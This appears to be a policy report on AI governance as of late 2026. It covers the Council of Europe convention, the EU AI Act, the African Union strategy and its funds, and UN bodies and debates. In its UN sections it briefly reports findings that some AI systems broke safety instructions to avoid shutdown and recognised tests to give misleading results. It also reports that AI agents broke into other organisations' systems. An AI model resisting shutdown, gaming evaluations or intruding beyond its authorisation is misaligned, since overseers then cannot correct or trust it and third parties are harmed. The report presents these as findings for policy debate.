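Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the website of the Council's secretary general, Alain Berset. The EU is not a member, so four more parties have to ratify, including at least three member states.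 The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which would be 1 April 2027 if all four ratified in December 2026.

The United States signed the Council of Europe convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, under President Joe Biden. It has not ratified the convention, and the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance makes ratification unlikely before 2029. The signature therefore reflects the support of one administration, and a later one could ignore it without legal consequences.

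The convention will add little for companies in the EU, because the EU declared on ratifying it that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act. The EU's compliance therefore depends partly on the Act's timetable, and its legislators agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk rules in the same month. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies, while Ukraine chose the looser option of "other appropriate measures". These declarations remain statements of intent until more states ratify the convention.

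### The four questions

Neither the United States nor China has accepted the AI Act, but their companies must comply with it to sell in Europe. Most of the leading American developers signed the code of practice, but Meta refused, and no Chinese company has signed. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China has not signed it.

The Act affects the AI race through the duties it sets for developers of the most advanced models. Neither the Act nor the convention limits chips, the pace of development or military use.

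Because of the Act, companies have published summaries of their training data and answered the AI Office's questions, and some will have to change image generators to meet the new ban. There is no good evidence that the Act has stopped or slowed a frontier model, though enforcement began only four months ago. The Act also restricts EU governments, for example in how their police use facial recognition. It has not visibly changed what the US or Chinese government does, and the convention has changed nothing yet.

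Competition helped to delay the Act's high-risk rules and to loosen some of them permanently, although late standards would probably have caused a delay anyway. The rules on frontier models stayed intact and enforcement became stronger, so the EU has given way mostly on rules that would have burdened its own companies and public authorities.

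## The African Union's continental strategy

The EU loosened its AI law partly for fear of falling behind the United States and China. Most African governments are much further behind, and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy is mainly a plan for catching up. Since the AU adopted it in 2024, more African countries have written AI policies, but they have raised little of the money they hoped for, and foreign suppliers seem to set the terms of most large projects.

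### How the strategy came about

Work on the strategy began in 2019, when African communications ministers asked member states to form a working group on AI and study a common African position. Ministers approved an outline in November 2023. The AU Commission, the union's executive, held online consultations in April 2024 and finished the text, which the Executive Council, a body of national ministers, adopted in Accra on 18–19 July, according to the African Union.

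The fifteen action areas serve five aims: using AI for development, building skills and infrastructure, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. During the preparation phase in 2025 and 2026, governments are supposed to write national strategies, while the AU sets up an advisory board, designates centres of excellence and looks for funding. The main projects start in 2028, after a review in 2027.

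The African Union wants most of the money for its AI strategy to come from African governments and companies, so that the continent controls its own AI. The strategy's passage on funding gives no figure and does not set contributions.

With the preparatory phase almost over, the AU has mostly published plans and held meetings. Its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, published a more detailed roadmap in February 2025. That May, leaders and officials from more than 40 countries discussed AI in Addis Ababa, according to PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* (2025). In February 2026, heads of state named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI.

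The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), issued in April, shows the gaps in the Union's AI plans. The Council asked the Commission to "expedite" an African Fund for AI, "explore" creating a centre of excellence, and finish a common position on AI, peace and development. Ministers had first raised the idea of a common stance seven years earlier.

### The Kigali declaration and its fund

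The most ambitious promise came in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which was made outside the AU's own procedures. Ministers and officials signed it at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. The Star (2025) reported that Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, unveiled the text with support from the Gates Foundation. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states as signatories, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies that promotes digital technology. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are not on the list.

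The signatories promised shared datasets, computing centres in every region and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic money, but the declaration does not specify how much any contributor would pay.

Nine months later, nobody had settled who would contribute or how the fund would work, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). African public debt averaged 66 percent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, so governments had little money to contribute.

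By March 2026 the Africa AI Council, which the declaration had endorsed as a coordinating body, was considering a fund of $2.5 billion, about 4 percent of the original sum. It is unclear whether this would replace the larger fund or be its first stage. THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* lists planned uses that add up to only $1 billion, half of which would go into other investment funds. The same plan put Africa's needs by 2030 at $9 billion for data centres and $1.5 billion for the power to run them. There is no good evidence that anyone has paid into either version.

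The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in February 2026 and met in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* that they are seeking $1 billion a year and plan to start in five countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027. In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund, which Whitehead (2026) described in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* as the anchor for a wider $50 billion.

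The Africa AI Council now has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December Smart Africa launched a network of experts to help them, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

### From a continental strategy to national law

To put the AU strategy into effect, a government has to write its own policy, draft a bill for the parts that need legal backing and get it through parliament. It then needs a regulator with staff and money. Most African countries have reached only the early steps.

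When the AU adopted its strategy, it counted six members with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By April 2026, more than 20 African countries had an AI strategy or policy framework, according to *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026). The later count includes policy frameworks as well as stand-alone strategies, so the real increase is smaller than it looks. The AU's influence on the increase is also uncertain, since Mauritius published its strategy in 2018 and Egypt adopted one in 2021, well before the AU's strategy existed.

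Laws on personal data are much more common than laws on AI. About 45 African countries have a data protection law, and 39 have a working authority to enforce it, up from fewer than 10 in 2015. These figures come from a report by the Lawyers Hub, a digital law organisation in Nairobi, and a French development agency, summarised in *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026). The report also found that governments were writing strategies faster than they were building the institutions to carry them out. Zimbabwe, for example, launched an AI strategy in 2026, but in May none of the bodies it proposed was operating. The country's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles for the strategy in November, according to *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026).

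Kenya has gone further than most African countries. In 2024 it still grouped AI with other new technologies such as blockchain, but it now has an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 and a plan to carry it out. Williams reported in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (2026) that the government aims to lay more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027, build data centres and create datasets for training models locally.

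Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would add legal force by creating an AI commissioner, regulating deepfakes and classifying systems by risk. The AU strategy encouraged governments to regulate AI, but Kenya's drafters took their main legal tool, risk classification, from the EU's AI Act. The Lawyers Hub warned in its report that the bill's credibility depends on funding the commissioner from the first day.

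Ghana has put more emphasis on money. President John Mahama launched its strategy on 24 April 2026 with commitments of $250 million for a national computing centre and $20 million for early work, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ghana's Defining Pairing* (2026), a favourable opinion article. The article does not show that the government has spent the money. Ghana also wants to collect a trillion tokens (short pieces of text that models process) in Ghanaian languages by 2030. It modelled its planned Responsible AI Office on offices in Singapore and Britain.

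South Africa, which has more AI organisations than any other African country by the AU's count, has not yet adopted an AI policy. The government published a draft in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month, after reviewers found that at least 10 percent of its academic references did not exist. On 20 November President Cyril Ramaphosa promised an action plan within 90 days, according to *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*. The government aims to have a revised policy in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *AI Infrastructure Becomes Africa's Next Strategic Investment Battleground* (2026).

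### What African countries are competing for

African governments compete for data centres, investment and skilled people, and for the ability to run AI without depending entirely on foreigners. None of them is trying to build the world's best model.

Africa has a severe shortage of computing power, with 0.6 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Techeconomy's *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity* (2026). Only about 5 percent of African AI researchers can get the computing power they need, and the rest rely on shared or free tools, as Okolo notes. At the Nairobi AI Forum (2026), Italian-backed organisations offered 130 African innovators 1.5 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run most AI. That equals about 170 GPUs running non-stop for a year, which is useful for adapting existing models but tiny by frontier AI standards.

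More chips would not solve the problem without electricity. Africa generates 3 percent of the world's electricity, and some 600 million Africans have none, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026). In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. The project is now on hold because of disputes over electricity and financing, and Kenyan officials admit that the original design needed more power than the country could supply, according to TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset*.

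Investment and skills are just as scarce. African AI start-ups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03 percent of the world total, while American start-ups raised 81 percent. Okolo puts Africa's share of the world's AI specialists at about 1 percent. The data are poor, with estimates of the number of specialists in Africa ranging from 5,000 to 62,000.

Local languages may offer a better opening, since a Ghanaian developer has more reason than an American one to build a good assistant in Dagbani. Ghana's multilingual assistant, Aku, already works in Dagbani, Ewe, Ga, Gonja, Twi and English.

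Foreign companies provide most of the infrastructure that Africa lacks. Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for data centres and 5G laboratories, and Alibaba Cloud operates in South Africa. Okolo finds that Chinese firms are funding about ten times as much new power capacity in Africa as American firms, while Western governments have concentrated more on research, skills and ethical standards. An estimated 98 percent of African data is processed abroad, according to *East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund* (2026). A foreign government or company that controls the servers could use them as leverage in a dispute.

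### Who sets the terms of the deals

The United Arab Emirates' $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa, launched in November 2025, gives the clearest view of a deal's terms. A year later, about a tenth of the money was in use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The money goes through Abu Dhabi's export finance office, which can lend to African governments to buy products and services from Emirati companies. The office reported strong interest from exporters seeking to expand into Africa. The loans may well pay for useful projects, but they are close to the opposite of the "Africa-first" buying that 52 governments promised in Kigali.

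Other projects from 2025 and 2026 involve a wider range of partners.

| Project | Foreign partner | Scale | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and AI hub, Ghana | United Arab Emirates | $1 billion | Agreement signed | Okolo |
| Computing centres of Cassava Technologies, founded by a Zimbabwean businessman | Nvidia, which supplies the technology | $700 million programme | Announced in July 2025 | TechCabal |
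| Data centre at the Karuma hydropower plant, Uganda | Nvidia and European development agencies | 100 megawatts | First operations planned for late 2026 | *East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund* |
| National AI data centre, Zambia | Huawei | One national facility | Partnership formed in 2026 | Mondaq |

There is no sign that the AU strategy set the terms of any of these projects, though some fit its aims. The Ugandan centre would run on renewable energy, and its backers present it as a way to control African data. The Italian computing time supports work on food security, climate and local languages, all priorities of the strategy, but the organisers placed it within the Mattei Plan, Italy's policy for Africa. In April 2026 the AU's Peace and Security Council called for policies that would keep data in Africa and require suppliers to transfer technology and disclose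 source code. Nvidia and Huawei seem very unlikely to accept a source code requirement from a single African customer. The contracts may contain protections that the announcements leave out.

### Does the rivalry help?

Okolo argues that competition between foreign powers gives African governments an opportunity, since each supplier has to offer something and Africa holds minerals needed for AI hardware. Governments can avoid dependence by using several suppliers and insisting that the suppliers' systems work together. Ghana comes closest to this, with Emirati investment, a Google AI laboratory and its own planned computing centre. The US government's push to export American AI gives African governments more choice.

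A government can bargain only if it is able to refuse a deal, and few are. Kenya's data centre stalled because it lacked electricity and the parties had not agreed on financing, and no rival bidder is known to have stepped in. South Africa is in a stronger position, and Ramaphosa wants it to export computing services. An American threat to tax data centres has complicated that plan, though the US has not yet given details.

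Okolo also warns that rivalry could divide the continent and leave countries with heavy debts. The Kigali declaration does not stop signatories from making their own deals with Beijing, Washington or Abu Dhabi, and most seem to do so. The Africa AI Council thinks regional strategies could be more effective than national ones. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that the East African Community, a bloc of neighbouring states, has a draft regional strategy before its ministers. Joint purchasing would give its members more bargaining power, but they would have to agree on which country gets the data centre.

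A third dispute concerns regulation. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reports a complaint that the AU is trying to regulate something Africa does not own. The institute argues that the AU will not achieve its ambitions without massive investment in power and computing. Early rules could also make catching up more expensive. Kenya's bill borrows the approach of the EU's AI Act, under which the maker of a high-risk system faces estimated initial compliance costs of €193,000 to €330,000. Few African start-ups could afford that.

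So far, the evidence does not suggest that regulation is holding Africa back. Shortages of electricity and money have stopped projects, and few African AI rules are in force. Governments also have reasons to regulate imported systems, because a foreign credit-scoring tool can treat Kenyan borrowers unfairly. The cost of regulation will matter more if Kenya passes its AI bill, but lighter rules for small firms would address much of that concern.

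The rivalry therefore probably helps countries that already have electricity and some money of their own more than it helps the rest. Joint funds and negotiation could spread the benefit, but AU members have not yet paid for either.

### The four questions

The strategy places no duties on the United States or China, which are not members of the AU. African governments have readily accepted the strategy, and 52 of them promised in Kigali to align their national policies with it.

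The strategy aims to get more computing power for Africa. It sets no limits on chips, model training or the pace of development, and it proposes only research and discussion on military AI.

The strategy has probably led some African governments to write AI policies sooner, although several had started before it existed. Kenya took its legal model from the EU, and Ghana looked to Singapore and Britain. There is no good evidence that the strategy has changed the terms of any foreign deal or what the United States or China does.

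The national AI race has not weakened the strategy's text, which stays in place until the 2027 review. It has probably made the AU's language stronger, since the Peace and Security Council now puts more weight on controlling data and technology. The strategy and the race proceed mostly separately, but the race affects Africa far more than the strategy affects the race.

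## The United Nations: resolutions, scientific panel and global dialogue

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and in September it told the Security Council that it rejected any global control of AI. The UN has continued its work on AI without American support, but it has not been able to compel any state to act.

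### Two resolutions, two sponsors

The Assembly adopted the American text, resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador, hoped the negotiations would be a model for talks on peace and security, including the responsible military use of AI.

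The General Assembly adopted China's resolution, 78/311, on 1 July, also without a vote. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called it largely symbolic and described China and the United States as competing to write the rules and to portray each other as a destabilising force. China had joined the sponsors of the American resolution only at the last minute.

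The United States and China each used the UN to advance their own interests, although their resolutions may also have been useful to others. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, which American companies were best placed to sell. The Chinese one was about help for developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership. Neither government gave up much by supporting its rival's resolution, because neither text limits chips, training or military use of AI.

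The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 committed the UN to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed a 39-member advisory body in 2023, but only for a year. The new panel was to be permanent and provide evidence to all governments.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

In November 2024 the president of the Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the negotiations on how the panel and the Dialogue would work, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

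Negotiators limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, which matters for the national AI race. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) noted only that the Compact itself dealt with that domain. The 17 July draft extended the limit to the activities of both bodies, and the final resolution kept that wording. The drafts do not show who asked for the change, but any government with an advanced army had a reason to want it.

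The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. On the same day the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* covers both decisions. The second Trump administration could therefore have forced a vote on the AI resolution but chose not to.

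The United States took a different position six months later, when Guterres presented his list of 40 panel members, and requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

| Date | Decision | Vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | None | Led the text | Co-sponsored |
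| 1 July 2024 | Resolution on capacity building | None | Co-sponsored | Led the text |
| 26 August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | None | Did not block consensus | Joined consensus |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against | In favour |

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". She urged the UN to stay away from technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. This is unusually direct evidence that the AI race shaped a government's position on a framework. AP (2026) reported that the US delegation also warned of bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had not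 chosen the members transparently enough. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to a state-owned bank. Another 72 countries did not vote, so the result is clearer evidence of Washington's isolation than of other countries' enthusiasm.

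### How the panel works

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the scientific panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, none can work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

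The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The panel reviews existing research and publishes one main report a year, along with shorter briefs on particular subjects. It presents the report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. It has no power to inspect companies or demand their data, and it depends on the UN's existing resources and donations. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can find that safety methods lag behind AI's abilities but cannot advise governments to slow development.

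In *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026), a patent lawyer compares the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The two have similar purposes, but governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel decides for itself what to publish. This makes the AI panel faster, and its first report came out less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members, but it also means that no government has agreed to the findings.

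### What the first report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened.

One main finding is that very few countries and companies control AI development. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. This five-to-one ratio is much smaller than the sixteen-to-one ratio that 80,000 Hours gives for all AI computing power, presumably because the two sources count different machines. Phillips also cites the report's figures on notable models. In 2025 American institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies developed 91 percent of notable models.

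The panel also found that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to measure or control them. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and giving misleading results.

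That last finding matters for any future agreement. If every model had to pass a test before release, a state could not rely on its rival's results if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test. Most governments could not check the results themselves because, according to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

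The panel calls the main difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they make major decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Dozens of instruments for governing AI already exist, but few people measure whether they work.

Other findings concern people AI serves badly. Only about 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the digital foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI, according to Phillips. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

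Specialists already knew much of this, and the members did not have to endorse every point. The report matters mainly because experts from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, put their names to it. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

### The Geneva Dialogue

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired. Before the meeting, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* invited written views from governments, companies, academics and civil society. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), universal access to AI was the only recurring theme in participants' statements that could lead to commitments.

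Access to AI appeals to most governments because they have no frontier developer to regulate, and a lack of electricity, computing power or trained staff is a more immediate problem for them than loss of control over a model built elsewhere. The UN's universal membership therefore shifts its agenda away from the AI race. The two countries that could slow frontier development have only two voices among nearly 170, and most of the others want more AI.

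An EJIL: Talk! analysis found that the statements also differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the statements by Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, so an omission from one speech is weak evidence of a government's views. The same analysis found that the statements contained very little about where governments could deal with AI as a threat to peace.

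The Dialogue adopted no rules, and the Assembly had not designed it to. The co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will inform the Assembly's review of the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly can also decide at that review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, so the United States will have another chance to oppose them.

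The ITU held its own AI summit in Geneva the same week and launched a commission to widen access to AI. Stokel-Walker reported that the commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is a member, and an open letter criticised the absence of civil society and academics. The ITU modelled the commission on a 2010 one on broadband, and a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

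The ITU's technical standards may have more practical effect. The Chinese-led work on testing AI models builds on a standard the ITU adopted in March 2025. Standards do not require a treaty, and companies have a commercial reason to follow them if customers ask for them. This gives China a way to gain influence through the UN system without American consent.

### The Security Council takes up loss of control

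Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and South Korea planned another for September 2025. The Center on International Cooperation noted that the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

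France called the Security Council meeting during its turn as president, after AI agents developed by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. French officials argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to expertise that could be used in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reported that a European diplomat also worried that algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war.

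Four experts and executives addressed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the most detailed account of their proposals.

All four wanted better reporting of incidents:

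- Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system.
- Altman wanted fast reporting and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share threats.
- Amodei proposed that states notify one another of incidents that affect global security.
- Delangue wanted companies to have to publish full records of what their agents did.

Amodei, Altman and Bengio agreed less about limits on AI. Amodei argued for narrow agreements that every country could accept, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways to verify that states comply. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Altman called for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, and thought companies should not build systems without strong evidence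 that they could keep them safe. Bengio wanted international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

Delangue was more worried about a few companies and countries having powerful AI that others lack. He wanted more open-source AI and warned against basing decisions on fear. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. In this case, safety and national advantage conflicted, because American safeguards led a customer to use a Chinese competitor's model.

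The executives had commercial interests in what they proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic could meet common testing standards more easily than smaller rivals could, and Hugging Face benefits when developers publish their models. Incident reporting is the proposal least likely to be self-serving, because Bengio also supported it and it would expose the companies' own failures.

### Washington and Beijing respond

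Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", using the term for AI that President Trump had introduced the day before. He argued that fast progress was no reason to pause or to create new global structures, and that each country should regulate AI for its own people. He accepted international discussion as long as it was limited to sharing good practice, and News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) quotes his warning that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance".

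Kratsios's speech followed Trump's argument to the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins overall. Trump said the United States led China "by a lot" and mocked warnings of disaster, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios did not deny that AI needs safeguards, and pointed to government work with developers on testing and to new centres for sharing information about security flaws. But he objected to anyone outside the United States setting the terms.

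China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead in a "quest for digital hegemony". He did not name the United States, but dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took it to be his target. He also criticised a technology "clique" that pushes other countries to avoid Chinese products, and argued that AI should not become a game for the rich. He called for open-source development, emergency response and cross-border cooperation.

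Fu's position was closer to that of most UN members, but it also served Chinese interests. Open-source cooperation helps China, whose best models are mostly open-weight, and complaints about monopoly are a way to attack American chip controls. He did not offer to limit China's own AI development.

The other permanent members took different positions. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls, a position closer to Washington's than to Paris's. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, argued that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and asked states to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety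 rules* (2026) reported.

The Security Council's September meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development. This was predictable, because the United States could have vetoed any binding resolution. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot still called the meeting the first stage of an "irreversible" international effort to regulate AI. As its organiser he had reason to be optimistic, but a permanent member can still block the next stage.

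### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Assembly's resolutions, the panel and the Dialogue all leave out military AI, but a UN arms conference in Geneva has spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On 21 November 2026 governments there agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text.

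Governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The United States therefore accepted a faster timetable than it wanted without giving up its main demand, that the agreement be non-binding.

This is the only UN process that deals directly with a military use of AI that the competing states want for themselves. Agreeing to draft rules commits them to little, and the harder choice will come when there is a text. Verification will also be difficult, because the same drone could fly with or without a human operator depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which by looking. If the rules are non-binding and unverifiable, a state that fears its rival's weapons will have little reason to rely on them.

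### Can shared evidence change what states want?

Many observers believe that the UN can bring governments together but cannot make rules for AI, and its record supports this view. The General Assembly can only make recommendations, the panel cannot give advice, the Dialogue produces a summary, and a permanent member can block Security Council action. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, told Stokel-Walker that a treaty before the 2027 Dialogue would be "difficult".

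Guterres and Bengio hope that scientific evidence will help governments govern AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". As the two-state example showed, a credible common estimate of the danger could persuade a government not to rush, even if there were no penalty for rushing. The panel seems well suited to providing such an estimate, because a Chinese official may trust a report that Chinese scientists helped produce more than a warning from an American company.

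Kratsios started from almost the same premise as Guterres, telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He concluded that each country should build its own expertise. The panel's finding that most countries cannot assess frontier models supports both his conclusion and Guterres's, so that finding alone does not settle who should govern AI.

There is little sign so far that the panel has changed the estimates that matter most. Its report had been public for almost three months when Trump dismissed the warnings about AI. The panel also published a detailed brief on the OpenAI agents' attack just as the Assembly session opened, which gave governments a common account to discuss. But the United States and China were discussing notifications of serious AI incidents before the Council met, and they agreed bilaterally to set up their incident channel the day after it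 met. The breaches themselves are a more likely cause of that agreement than the UN's account of them.

The countries in the race also have the least to learn from the panel. The American government works directly with frontier developers and can see unpublished test results. Ministers in Ghana or Uruguay have no such access, so the panel helps them far more. Their governments could use its evidence to set conditions on the AI they buy or to press the leading states for reporting rules, but this influence would be slow.

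The sceptics are therefore right about the UN's record. It is still reasonable to expect shared evidence to help, and the fuller report and the review in 2027 will test this better. The clearest sign of success would be a competing state changing a policy and citing the panel's findings as the reason.

### The four questions

Both the United States and China supported the 2024 resolutions and let the Assembly create the panel and the Dialogue. Since then China has continued to support them, while the United States has voted against the panel's members and rejected global governance of AI.

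The resolutions, the panel and the Dialogue do not limit chips, model training or the pace of development, and they exclude military AI. The panel studies how concentrated computing power is but cannot recommend a response. The autonomous weapons talks touch on military competition, although they have not yet produced any rules.

There is no good evidence that the UN's work has changed how the United States or China acts. Some of its influence may be hard to detect, since officials rarely explain which report changed their minds.

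The AI race has affected the UN more than the UN has affected the race. The United States and China have both used the UN to compete, first by sponsoring rival resolutions and later by attacking each other's ambitions in the Security Council. When the United States turned against the scientific panel, it weakened the UN's AI work by ending the consensus on which that work had rested. The work continues with the support of most other states, but without that of the country leading the race.

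## The AI summits, China's proposed world organisation and American AI exports

Governments also negotiate about AI outside the United Nations. Since 2023 they have held four summits, whose focus has moved from the dangers of the most advanced models towards investment and access. In July 2026 China founded an international organisation for AI, and in November the United States picked the first groups of companies for a programme to export complete AI systems. The two countries are courting many of the same governments, so they now compete over governance too.

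### From safety to investment

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The online guide *International AI Safety Summits* counts 28 countries and the EU as signatories. The United States and China both signed, but no signatory promised any limits on AI.

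At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals by the next summit. China attended but did not sign the agreement, for reasons that remain unclear.

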